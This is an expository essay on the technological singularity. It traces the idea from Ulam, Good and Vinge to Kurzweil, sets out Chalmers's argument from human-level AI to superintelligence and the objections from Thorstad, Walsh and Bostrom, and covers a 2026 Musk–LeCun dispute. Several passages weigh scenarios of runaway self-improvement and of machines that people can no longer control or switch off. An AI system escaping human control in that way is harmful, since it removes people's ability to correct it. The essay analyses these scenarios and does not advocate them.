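# The technological singularity: whether the idea is coherent, and how to plan for it without a date or a destination

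## What is meant by a technological singularity

The technological singularity is a supposed period in which machine intelligence speeds up its own improvement and so changes the world faster than people can foresee or steer. The idea goes back to the middle of the twentieth century, when a few mathematicians noticed that a machine able to do every kind of intellectual work could also design machines. For decades it was discussed mostly in science fiction and among futurists, but in 2026 it came up in a letter to investors and at a meeting of the International Monetary Fund. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) gathers statements from Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and the brothers who founded the payments company Stripe, all of whom hold that the singularity has already begun, though they do not all mean the same thing by it.

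### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The word "singularity" entered the subject through the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's 1958 tribute to John von Neumann, a founder of modern computing. Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed, in his paraphrase, to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", past which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. The remark does not mention thinking machines. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, took von Neumann to be talking about ordinary progress, and that seems the natural reading.

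In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, the British statistician I. J. Good (1959) imagined setting a capable enough machine to design a better one. An "explosion" would then follow, and people would no longer need to work. He thought that whether this ended in utopia or in the extermination of the human race would depend on how the machines handled it. The version usually quoted is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), which most writers date to 1965. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could do the same, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called the first such machine the last invention that people need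 ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

Good did not say how fast the process would be (a better machine might take a month to design, or thirty years), and he did not claim that the aftermath would be unpredictable. The philosopher David Chalmers later restated Good's passage as a formal argument with explicit premises.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction author, gave the idea its present name. In a 1983 piece for *Omni* magazine he compared the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence to the knotted space-time at the centre of a black hole, and ten years later he developed the idea in a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. He described four routes to such intelligence. Researchers might build AI, large computer networks might "wake up", people might join themselves to computers so closely that the pair counted as superhuman, or biologists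 might improve the brain directly. For Vinge, the singularity required something smarter than people, however it came about. Without that, he expected only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

The inventor Ray Kurzweil then brought the term to a mass readership with *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005. According to Kahn, Kurzweil kept Vinge's idea of machines overtaking humanity and added that people would merge with them through nanotechnology and brain-computer interfaces. He also predicted that the singularity would happen in about 2045.

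### Human-level AI, superintelligence and self-improvement

Human-level AI, which many writers call artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that does about as well as a capable person across nearly all intellectual work. A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Both definitions require breadth, so a chess program that beats every grandmaster is no closer to being a superintelligence because of its skill at chess.

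Vinge also made a distinction that later writers often forget, between "weak superhumanity", a human-equivalent mind running very fast, and "strong superhumanity", a mind of better quality. He doubted that speed could substitute for quality, since a dog's mind that ran through a thousand years of dog life in an afternoon would probably still have no human insight. If a singularity produced only weak superhumanity, a million fast, ordinary researchers would get through a great deal of science, but a human could in principle follow each step.

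Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing part or all of the work of building better AI systems, which then do that work better. This can happen in a laboratory, where one model writes code and runs experiments for the training of its successor. Telling the Future's *Is This the Singularity?* cites a report by Anthropic that its own models wrote 80% of its new code in May 2026. People often picture a single program rewriting its own code instead, and some denials that a singularity is under way rest on that picture. In the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), academics answered Altman that AI cannot yet learn on the run or make itself smarter. That may be true of a deployed model left alone, but a laboratory can still use models to build better ones. Forethought, a research organisation, separates feedback through software, chip technology and chip production,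 with the software loop the quickest because training a model takes less time than building a factory.

The term "intelligence explosion" now usually means an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Self-improvement is a mechanism that might produce such an explosion, but AI systems could also help build their successors for decades without one if each round of improvement were harder than the last.

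### Three senses of the word

The most useful classification of the claims is still Yudkowsky's (2007). Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, identified three schools of thought and gave each a modest "core" claim and a bolder "strong" one.

Accelerating change is the school of Kurzweil. Its core claim is that people expect about as much change as they have already lived through, and that this is a mistake, because technology feeds on itself. The strong claim is that technological change follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, so that a forecaster can read off when a given technology will arrive. It's worth noticing that an exponential curve contains no special point. If a quantity grows as $x(t) = x_0 e^{kt}$, its proportional growth rate is $k$ at every moment, and the curve in 2045 has the same shape as the curve in 1945. A date for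 the singularity on such a curve can only be the date at which it crosses some human benchmark that the forecaster has chosen. (Curves that shoot to infinity by a fixed date do exist, but they are not exponentials.)

Vinge's school holds that there is an event horizon in human affairs. Its core claim is that minds better than ours would make the future different in kind from anything before it. Its strong claim is that the future after such minds is absolutely unpredictable, because you would have to be at least as smart as a superhuman mind to know what it would do, just as you would have to play chess at the level of IBM's computer Deep Blue to know where it would move.

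The chess example doesn't prove the strong claim, because someone who knows a system's goal can predict the outcome without knowing how the system will reach it. A player who can't guess any of Deep Blue's moves can still be confident that it will beat him, because he knows it is designed to win. Vinge doesn't keep to the strong claim in his own essay either. He discussed human extinction and the jobs that human-grade minds might hold in a post-human economy, and he thought the best guesses would come from thinking about strong superhumanity.

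Good and Yudkowsky himself belong to the intelligence explosion school. Intelligence produces technology, so technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. In the strong version, each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as each fission in a critical mass of uranium triggers more than one other, and the process reaches superintelligence before physical limits stop it. Suppose that each improvement triggers $k$ more. If $k$ is below one, the process dies out after a total of $1/(1-k)$ improvements, including the first, so $k = 0.5$ gives two and $k = 0.9$ gives ten. If $k$ is above one, the total has no limit in the model. A feedback loop can therefore produce large gains without running away. The condition also doesn't specify how long each step takes, and a chain reaction with five years between steps would not look like an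 explosion to anyone living through it.

Yudkowsky observed that the core claims support one another, while the strong ones tend to conflict. Extending today's curve of computer progress to 2099 contradicts both the strong horizon claim, that the future beyond superhuman AI is unpredictable, and the claim that progress will leave the old curve once machines take over the research. Those two claims also fit badly together, since a forecast that intelligence will climb steeply towards physical limits describes a period that would be unpredictable under the strong horizon claim.

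Vinge drew on all three schools without contradicting himself, because he relied on the hardware trend only up to the arrival of superhuman intelligence. Newspaper summaries are less careful. In *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) describes Kurzweil's singularity as an unmistakable break after which nobody can predict technological progress. That is an odd view to attribute to Kurzweil, who is best known for predicting such progress from smooth curves.

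### What the black hole gets right and wrong

In general relativity a singularity and an event horizon are different things in different places. The singularity is where the equations stop giving sensible answers. The event horizon is a boundary some way out from it, and nothing that crosses the boundary inward, light included, can come back or send a signal back. For a black hole of mass $M$ that does not rotate, one standard measure of the curvature of spacetime at distance $r$ from the centre is

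$$K = \frac{48\,G^2 M^2}{c^4 r^6}$$

where $G$ is the gravitational constant and $c$ the speed of light. $K$ grows without limit as $r$ shrinks to zero, which is the singularity. At the horizon, where $r = 2GM/c^2$, it has an ordinary finite value, and the larger the black hole the smaller that value. An astronaut who fell into a big enough one would notice nothing in particular while crossing.

Popular accounts regularly confuse a black hole's singularity with its horizon. ArtsJournal's *When Technology Is Smarter Than We Are* describes Vinge as comparing the future to "the singularity at the edge of a black hole", but the edge of a black hole is its horizon.

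Vinge's phrase about a point "where our models must be discarded" fits the physics of a singularity. Most physicists read the infinity in the equations as a sign that the theory has failed there and that a better one would give a different answer. By the same reasoning, if a model of AI progress breaks down at some date, we have learned about the model's limits. The comparison to a horizon also has some merit. Someone could cross a horizon without noticing, and a society might likewise not notice when it passes the last point at which it could change course.

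The comparison with a black hole misleads in two ways. First, a black hole's horizon has a definite location regardless of what anyone knows, whereas the limit of prediction moves as people approach it. Forecasters in 2026 can say far more about AI in 2030 than Vinge could in 1993. Second, whatever crosses a black hole's horizon is both hidden from view and unable to return, but in human affairs unpredictability and irreversibility can occur separately. Next month's weather is unpredictable, but nobody has lost control of anything as a result, while a society could hand over its decisions to machines in a way that was entirely foreseeable and could not be undone. Anyone who says that we have passed the event horizon should say whether they mean that the future is unpredictable or that the change is irreversible. Clark (2026), in *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun*, called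 his speech "Inside the Event Horizon" but told his audience what to expect in the coming years, so he can hardly have meant that the future was unpredictable.

### Three tests of coherence, and a case from November 2026

Asking whether the idea of a singularity is coherent means asking three separate questions. The first is whether the parts of the claim contradict each other. The second is whether a singularity is physically and economically possible, because a logically consistent process may still run out of chips, electricity or money. The third is whether the claim is specific enough for someone to check it or plan for it.

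The strong claims of the three schools are inconsistent with one another, and whether each is possible must be judged separately. Public discussion of the singularity is weakest in content, and an exchange between Musk and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, shows how.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He published the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. Eisenstadt and Metz, in *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis*, reported that Andrew Sutherland of MIT had verified it on his own machine and had seen at least three other verifications. Two organisations that support Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the result the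 next day, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). So the result looks sound, though mathematicians had hardly begun to understand the proof's some 17 million lines of code.

Musk responded on 22 November, "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity", as quoted at the top of El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026). His post named no model and offered no evidence. LeCun replied sarcastically that this superintelligence still could not manage "level-5" driving, which requires no human help in any conditions. He said most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours, while the companies have billions of hours of training data. He added that robots could not match an untrained eight-year-old either. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon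 Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) prints his reply in full.

The two men use "superintelligence" differently. Musk seems to mean peak performance, since a machine did something that the best human minds had failed to do for more than 150 years. LeCun means breadth and how quickly a mind learns something new. He made a similar point in May, when The Decoder (2026) reported him citing a line attributed to the psychologist Jean Piaget, that intelligence is what you do when you don't know. LeCun's usage fits the definition given above better, because that definition requires superiority in virtually all domains of interest. Readers objected that the 17-year-old brings 17 years of experience to those 20 hours, and that self-driving cars already carry paying passengers. These are fair objections to his example, but they don't show that a mathematical proof is evidence of general ability.

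But LeCun's reply isn't evidence against a singularity. An intelligence explosion needs machines that are very good at AI research, and such machines might be very bad at driving. Musk's evidence doesn't establish a singularity either. A single proof, however great, doesn't measure a rate of change or show whether Claude can build a better Claude. Of the three senses, Musk's "Singularity" is closest to Vinge's, which is defined by superhuman intelligence, but that reading is hard to reconcile with Musk's earlier statements. He had said in January that "we have entered the singularity", and a few weeks later, reacting to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, he referred to its "very early stages" (Fortune, 2026). If a singularity requires superhuman intelligence, that should have arrived by January too. Perhaps he thinks it had, and that only the unequivocal kind came in November. What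 he wrote is vague enough to allow this reading and many others.

Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the industry, had made the same complaint in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, after Altman's declaration in July. As far as he knew, none of these executives had defined the term, so he tried several definitions himself. People could still switch the systems off and had not merged with computers, and current systems could do at most two of the ten tasks that he thought an AI better than the best humans should manage. Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group gave Quiroz-Gutierrez another criterion, that AI must set its own goals and sustain itself. These standards are reasonable, but the critics chose them, and an executive can always reply that he meant something else.

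Other versions of the claim are more specific. The Stripe founders dated the singularity to 1 January 2026, and the company told Kahn that since then new sign-ups had risen 50% on the year before and incorporations through one of its products had more than doubled. Anyone can track those figures, but an ordinary boom in new businesses would produce them too. Clark tied the word to the pace of science. He told his audience that research productivity has fallen in most countries for half a century while the number of researchers grew, and he expects AI to speed up science as a whole. His claim could turn out false, since economists could look for that reversal over the coming years and not find it. If they do find it, that will be good evidence for accelerating change in its modest sense. Finding out whether AI research in particular has begun to accelerate itself would require a separate measurement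 inside the laboratories.

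## The argument from human-level AI to superintelligence

I. J. Good made his case for the ultraintelligent machine in a few sentences, so it is hard to see which step a skeptic should dispute. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, restated it as a series of numbered premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise fails. Philosophers still debate his version.

### Three premises and a rider

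Chalmers calls a system AI if it is at least as intelligent as an average human, and AI+ if it is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, his term for superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. This is a higher bar than greatly exceeding the best human performance in virtually all domains. His argument then runs:

1. Before long, there will be AI.
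2. If there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. If there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++ before too long.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so the conclusion also has a timescale of centuries. He chose these figures to be cautious, though he thought it reasonable to read "soon after" as "within years". In 2010 he wrote that he would be surprised by human-level AI within the next three decades, but he gave it a better than even chance before 2100.

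Every line of the argument also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their existing capacity to create intelligent systems. Examples include a nuclear war, a decision not to build the next system, and a government ban on building it. Chalmers avoided defining a defeater as anything that would prevent a singularity, because that would make the conclusion nearly trivial. He thought that a lack of will, or active prevention, was the most likely thing to stop the process.

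Chalmers lists a lack of energy or money among the possible defeaters, but he acknowledges in a footnote that a system without resources could instead be said to lack the capacity in the first place. The classification matters because, if a shortage of chips counts as a defeater, a process that stalls at AI+ for lack of chips doesn't refute his conclusion. Counting more kinds of shortage as defeaters makes the argument harder to refute but less useful for predicting what will happen.

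### From brains to AI, and from AI to AI+

Chalmers's main argument that there will be AI is that the brain is a machine, in the sense that its parts interact according to laws, and that people will eventually be able to emulate it. Emulating the brain means simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate behaviour, and such an emulation would be AI. The philosophers J. R. Lucas and Hubert Dreyfus and the physicist Roger Penrose have denied that a computer could do what the brain does. Chalmers answers that an AI needn't be an ordinary computer. If the brain relies on some exotic quantum process, as Penrose believes, engineers could build a machine that uses the same process. John Searle and Ned Block object that a perfect behavioural copy might have no mind. Chalmers avoids this objection by measuring intelligence through behaviour alone, since a system affects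 the rest of the world through its outputs.

Chalmers also argues from evolution. Blind variation and selection produced human intelligence, so people, who can plan ahead, should manage it much faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom later pointed out a selection effect in this reasoning. Even if intelligence evolves on only one planet in a trillion, anyone who asks how hard that was will be living on such a planet, so we can infer little about the difficulty from our existence. Chalmers took the point seriously enough to rely mainly on the emulation argument.

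The leading AI systems of 2026 came from machine learning rather than either of these routes. Chalmers had listed machine learning as another possibility. The emulation argument is now most useful as a reason to think that human-level AI is possible at all.

For the step to AI+, Chalmers relies on "extendible" methods, which people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Sexual reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because doing it better doesn't produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation isn't obviously extendible either, since a more faithful copy of a brain is no smarter than the original. By contrast, almost every program and learning algorithm written so far could be improved. It would be a strange coincidence if human intelligence were exactly the highest level possible, or the highest that humans can build.

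Chalmers says that once AI comes from an extendible method, AI+ follows by definition, but the definition alone doesn't establish this. His AI only has to match an average person, while AI+ has to surpass the most intelligent person alive, so the method must extend from average human intelligence to beyond the highest. A method that people can keep improving for decades seems likely to extend that far.

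In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) gave several reasons to think a singularity improbable. *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), a reply to Walsh, quotes his objection that the argument confuses being intelligent at a task with being able to improve one's intelligence at it. Walsh's example is a sentence by Chalmers about improving the learning algorithm behind an AI. But in that sentence people do the improving, and people plainly can improve learning algorithms. Walsh's distinction seriously weakens the argument only at the later step, where machines take over the work of improvement.

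### The induction and the proportionality thesis

Chalmers argues from AI+ to AI++ by turning Good's reasoning into a mathematical induction. The first AI+ system is $AI_1$, its creator is $AI_0$, and $\delta$ is the difference in intelligence between them. If every system in the line can build a successor at least $\delta$ more intelligent than itself, and does so, then $AI_1$ builds $AI_2$, $AI_2$ builds $AI_3$, and after enough rounds the total gain exceeds any given level.

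The logic is fine, and the dispute is over whether every system really can build a better successor. Chalmers derives this from his proportionality thesis, which is that increases in intelligence "always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems". He also gives a formal version. Let $G(x)$ be the amount of some capacity that system $x$ has, and let $G'(x)$ be the highest amount of it in any system that $x$ is able to create. The thesis is that whenever $G(a) > G(b)$,

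$$\frac{G'(a)}{G'(b)} \ge \frac{G(a)}{G(b)}$$

Suppose people can build a system $\delta$ times as capable as they are, with $\delta$ greater than one. By the thesis, that system can build something at least $\delta$ times as capable as the best that people could have built, and so at least $\delta$ times as capable as itself. After $n$ rounds, the newest system is at least $\delta^n$ times as capable as people.

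The argument depends heavily on whether the gains hold up. In a simple example, the human level is 100 and the first system is 10% better, at 110.

| Gain in each round | After 1 | After 2 | After 5 | After 10 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% every time | 110 | 121 | 161 | 259 | no limit |
| 10% divided by the number of the round | 110 | 115.5 | 124.8 | 133.0 | no limit |
| 10%, then half as much each time | 110 | 115.5 | 120.6 | 121.3 | approaches 121.4 |

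The halving sequence is Chalmers's own example of how the thesis might fail. Walsh likewise wrote that a system could improve itself infinitely often while the total change stayed bounded. But the total isn't always bounded when gains shrink. If the gain in each round is 10% divided by the number of the round, the total grows without limit, but it takes more than 600 rounds to double, which in practice is hardly better than having a limit.

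Chalmers needs the thesis to hold only for one class of systems and for a limited number of rounds. If AI++ means a hundredfold increase, steady gains of 10% per round would reach it in 49 rounds. Finishing within thirty years would require rounds of about seven months. At two years a round, the process would take almost a century, which isn't "soon after" even on his generous reading. His support for the timing is a remark that AI+ systems will run on much faster hardware than brains. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives the general rule that a literal singularity requires gains that add up to infinity and generation times that add up to a finite total.

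### Whether intelligence has a single scale

Calling one system "10% more intelligent" than another presupposes a scale of intelligence, and it is fair to doubt that there is one. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, treats intelligent behaviour as complex behaviour that helps a system reach its goals. If two systems have very different goals, this description may not tell us which is more intelligent, let alone by what percentage. The AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, relative to a range of tasks and allowing for prior knowledge and experience. By this definition, one system can be more intelligent than another on some ranges of tasks and less intelligent on others. Yann LeCun relies on a similar idea when he compares AI with a 17-year-old learning to drive.

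Chalmers answers by dropping the word "intelligence". His argument needs only a capacity $G$ that helps its owner create systems with more of $G$, and a second capacity $H$ that people care about and that rises when $G$ rises far enough. $G$ might be programming ability and $H$ some kind of scientific reasoning. $H$ can rise more slowly than $G$. If a hundredfold rise in $H$ takes a thousandfold rise in $G$, and $G$ grows 10% a round, the process needs 73 rounds instead of the 49 it would need if the two rose together. Chalmers admits that some capacities may not rise with $G$ at all, and he finds an explosion in the capacity to do science more plausible than one in the capacity to be happy.

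This reply works, and even David Thorstad, a Vanderbilt University philosopher and sharp critic of the idea, agrees. In *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, an episode of the podcast Into AI Safety, he said people were wrong to think that the difficulty of defining intelligence defeats the argument. If machines quickly surpass humans on a hundred reasoning tests, it won't be much comfort to hear that the abilities tested aren't really intelligence.

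The choice of units is a harder problem. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) summarises Walsh's point that growth that looks exponential on one measure can look linear on another, such as a logarithmic scale. Chalmers concedes that for any measure on which his argument succeeds, there is almost certainly a rescaled one on which it fails. For instance, if machines' score $I$ doubles forever, the rescaled score $1 - 1/I$ rises towards 1 but never reaches it, though the machines are the same. Chalmers therefore restricts himself to measures that fit our intuitions about intelligence well enough for AI++ to be recognisably far beyond us. That's reasonable, but it means nobody can test the proportionality thesis until somebody ties the scale to what machines can do.

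Walsh also asked why the human level should be a special threshold. Chalmers's paper contains a good answer. In principle the threshold needn't be special, because a much less intelligent system could start the process if it could improve itself. Humans matter because they are the clearest case so far of something that might build a system more intelligent than itself.

### The commentators of 2012

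The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers present the argument in a talk and complained, in a piece for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, that Chalmers refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++. That may be true of the talk, but the paper defines all three. The definitions rest on a measure of intelligence that Chalmers assumes but doesn't supply.

The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* ran a symposium of 26 responses, which Chalmers answered in 2012 in *The Singularity: A Reply*. By his count, about seven of the contributors rejected the singularity outright, but only three of those engaged with his premises in detail.

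One of the three, the computer scientist Drew McDermott, said the argument was unsound because a series of ever smaller improvements can reach a limit. Chalmers replied that he had stipulated a minimum step $\delta$, which rules out such a series. McDermott was right about the mathematics, but he presented a reason to doubt a premise as a flaw in the logic.

Selmer Bringsjord argued that a machine confined to ordinary computation could never create a machine capable of more than ordinary computation, so ordinary AI could never lead to AI++. Chalmers answered that minds within a single computational class may range from mice to Einstein, and that nothing suggests Einstein is near the top of that class.

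Jesse Prinz suggested that if a singularity is likely, then superintelligent beings have probably simulated many worlds already, we are probably living in one of them, and our creators will probably destroy us before we become a threat. Chalmers thought that such beings would more likely run millions of simulations unwatched and collect the statistics afterwards, in which case they would have little to fear from us. Prinz also mentioned disease, weapons and environmental ruin. All of these are defeaters, so Chalmers's argument would stand even if Prinz were right about every one of them. Prinz's objection does show how little the conclusion establishes when it holds only in the absence of defeaters.

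Robin Hanson, an economist, complained that the conclusion was too weak, because human intelligence is already rising and would reach AI++ by itself. Chalmers calculated that, with IQ scores rising by about three points a decade, 300 years would add 90 points. That might give AI+, but it would fall far short of AI++, which requires a gap like the one between a mouse and a human.

A teacher in an audience at Berkeley challenged Good's argument with a parallel one. A superteacher would be a teacher who surpasses every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could produce even better ones, and a "teaching explosion" must follow. Nobody believes this conclusion, yet the argument has the same form as Good's. Chalmers says it fails because a teacher who is 10% better doesn't produce pupils who are 10% better, and because the brain limits what any teaching can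 achieve. The proportionality thesis therefore doesn't hold for teaching. Since the form of Good's argument proves nothing by itself, its defenders have to show that designing AI is unlike teaching in this respect.

Chalmers more or less agreed. He said he was mildly disappointed that none of his commentators had focused on the proportionality thesis, because he thought his argument might depend largely on it.

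### Bostrom's version

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) puts the question in terms of speed. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, gives his formula as

$$\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimisation power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimisation power is the design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the amount of that effort needed to raise the system's intelligence by one unit.

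When the system does its own design work, optimisation power in the formula rises in proportion to the system's intelligence $I$. If recalcitrance is constant, the rate of change is proportional to $I$ and growth is exponential. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to $I$, the two cancel and growth is linear. If recalcitrance falls as $1/I$, the rate is proportional to $I^2$, and in the model intelligence becomes infinite in a finite time. In Bostrom's version of this last case, this takes 18 months.

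So he needs a reason to expect recalcitrance to fall, and part of his case is historical. If a roughly constant research effort has doubled the capability of computers every 18 months, through better hardware and software, then capability has grown at a rate proportional to itself. Since that rate equals effort divided by recalcitrance, recalcitrance must have been falling as $1/I$.

Thorstad rejects both suppositions. Economists estimate that the research effort needed to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, so effort was not constant. Intelligence did not keep pace with hardware either. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33 millionfold in fifty years, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

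The decisive objection to the historical argument is that transistors are not a measure of intelligence. If they were, Bostrom's inference would survive the eighteenfold increase in effort, because recalcitrance in his formula is effort per unit gained. The effort per added transistor fell by a factor of more than 100,000 if the count doubled every two years over that period, although the effort per doubling rose. The dispute therefore comes back to the choice of scale.

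Thorstad also finds Bostrom's other reasons unconvincing. He finds it plausible that engineers could simplify the first brain emulation, run AI on better hardware, or train it on the whole Library of Congress, but he sees no reason why such improvements would continue all the way to superintelligence. He points out that humanity already has the Library of Congress, and that it has helped us only to a limited extent. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because no human has read the whole library, and training on enormous quantities of text has since made AI systems far more capable. Bostrom also suggests that a single clever software insight might be enough, or that a system might cross a threshold in general reasoning and begin improving itself. Both are possible, but Thorstad is right that Bostrom gives no evidence that either is likely.

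### Thorstad's reasons for doubt

Thorstad takes the singularity hypothesis to mean that the intelligence of self-improving machines will grow at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude beyond humans. He is willing to grant that general intelligence is a coherent notion and that machines may approach the human level, but he gives five reasons to doubt that such growth will occur.

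Thorstad starts from the principle that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Few things grow exponentially for long, and even fewer grow faster than that, so the hypothesis should start with a low probability. This argument is persuasive against Bostrom's 18 months but less so against Chalmers's "within decades". Thorstad notes that even if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years, which he thinks is often too slow to be called an explosion. But twenty years is within Chalmers's timeframe, so Chalmers could be right that human-level AI would lead to superintelligence even if Thorstad is right about the speed.

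Thorstad's next reason is that good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. He thinks the problems themselves cause this, whoever is working on them.

He then turns to bottlenecks. If a share $p$ of a process can be made $s$ times faster and the rest can't, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

However large $s$ becomes, the overall speedup never exceeds ten if nine-tenths of the work can be accelerated, or two if only half can. This is a good objection to unlimited acceleration, but it doesn't rule out dramatic acceleration, since ten years of AI progress in one year would feel like an explosion to most people. Thorstad also worries about physical constraints such as energy and the size of atoms.

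His last reason is that intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than the computing power behind it. He cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. In every field, computing power had grown exponentially while performance had improved only linearly. The chess and Go results are weaker evidence than they seem, because players' Elo ratings are logarithmic. A lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one, and 800 points means about a hundred to one, so a machine whose rating rises linearly improves its odds against any fixed opponent exponentially. Thorstad set aside the problem of measuring intelligence at the start, but it weakens his argument here. The weather and protein results don't have this particular weakness.

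Thorstad also finds that Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis with only one example. Chalmers observed that Alan Turing differed little from an average person, yet Turing designed a computer while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that one moment at the start of computing, before anyone had made the easy discoveries, can't show that gains will continue over many rounds of improvement. The example also conflates intelligence with skill at design. Plenty of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to invent a computer. If the comparison is only about design skill, the gap between Turing and an average person was not obviously small, and his computers had no obvious design skill. Chalmers never claimed that his argument was conclusive, but without the Turing example he has very little support for the thesis.

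### Replies to Thorstad

Tom Davidson of Forethought and a philosopher reply directly in *rebooting the singularity*. They distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one, which they consider much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety. They also defend the strong version, using evidence about progress in machine learning and a mathematical model of the conditions for rapid growth.

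A reader of the announcement doubted that adding copies of an AI researcher would increase research output the way adding human researchers does, because each person brings new ideas and training while the copies are identical. The co-author answered that copies can retrain and develop new ideas, and that a company that keeps hiring humans also has to accept less and less talented ones. The reader agreed that a couple of copies of a good engineer would help, but replied that a company staffed entirely by her copies would have all her blind spots, and that science advances through disagreement. The reader's objection seems at least as strong as the co-author's defence when there are a million copies.

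Speaking to Into AI Safety in October 2025, Thorstad criticized weak versions of the singularity hypothesis, which he described as predicting only that AI will improve until it reaches roughly the human level, without accelerating or leaping far beyond us. He said that this was an entirely different claim, and that people were using the word "weak" to back away from what they had said. According to him, everybody agreed until very recently that the singularity involved accelerating growth. He acknowledged that some researchers had built models that reach the opposite conclusion to his, but said he more often met people who had redefined the hypothesis or quietly lost interest in it.

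He is half right about the history. In 2010 Chalmers used "singularity" to mean an intelligence explosion through Good's mechanism, whether or not speed or intelligence became infinite, so his definition never required faster-than-exponential growth. But it did include a leap far beyond human intelligence, and anyone who gives that up is no longer defending Chalmers's conclusion.

In the abstract of a talk called *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, the speaker considers the most extreme scenarios highly improbable but finds it credible that self-improvement could quickly change AI systems in ways that matter for safety.

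### How much of the conclusion survives

The premise that there will be AI is well supported. The serious objections to it concern consciousness or a nonphysical mind, and critics such as Thorstad grant it for the sake of argument. The step from AI to AI+ is also likely to hold. It would be odd if evolution had happened to produce exactly the highest level of intelligence that people can build, and Chalmers allows decades for the method of building AI to improve.

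Nobody has shown whether the proportionality thesis holds for the dozens of rounds needed to reach AI++, and Turing is no evidence that it does. Thorstad's reasons make smooth, unlimited growth in intelligence very unlikely, but Chalmers's argument needs only enough gains to reach AI++, and those could come before growth levels off. On the philosophical arguments alone, it is reasonable to expect machines more intelligent than any human, absent defeaters, and to have no firm opinion about how much more intelligent they will become. Measurements of AI research could narrow that down, which further reflection on intelligence probably can't do.

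Chalmers has a fallback in case the gains do shrink. In his reply, he imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. He thinks it would be at least as far above us as we are above a dog, even if its methods were no better than ours. Strictly, this can't rescue his conclusion, because in 2010 he stipulated that speed alone doesn't count as intelligence. Vinge would have doubted the comparison too, since he thought speeding up a dog's mind would still leave it a dog's mind. But the distinction might not matter to people who had to deal with such a being.

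## Growth that reaches infinity in finite time

Chalmers's induction counts rounds of improvement and leaves open how long each round takes. Modellers who care about timing usually start from a differential equation. Let $A$ be some measure of an AI system's capability, and suppose that the speed of improvement depends on the capability reached so far:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^p$$

The constant $k$ sets the pace, and the exponent $p$ determines the shape of the curve. If $p = 0$, the speed is constant and $A$ grows linearly. If $p = 1/2$, doubling the capability raises the speed by only about 41%, and $A$ eventually grows as the square of time. If $p = 1$, doubling the capability doubles the speed, which gives exponential growth. If $p$ is above 1, doubling the capability more than doubles the speed, and $A$ passes every finite value before a fixed date, which mathematicians call a finite-time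 singularity. Bostrom's 18-month scenario, in which recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, has $p = 2$.

### The blow-up date

To find the date, write $p = 1 + \varepsilon$ with $\varepsilon$ positive, and look at $A^{-\varepsilon}$, which shrinks as $A$ grows. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{d}{dt}A^{-\varepsilon} = -\varepsilon A^{-\varepsilon-1}\,\frac{dA}{dt} = -\varepsilon k$$

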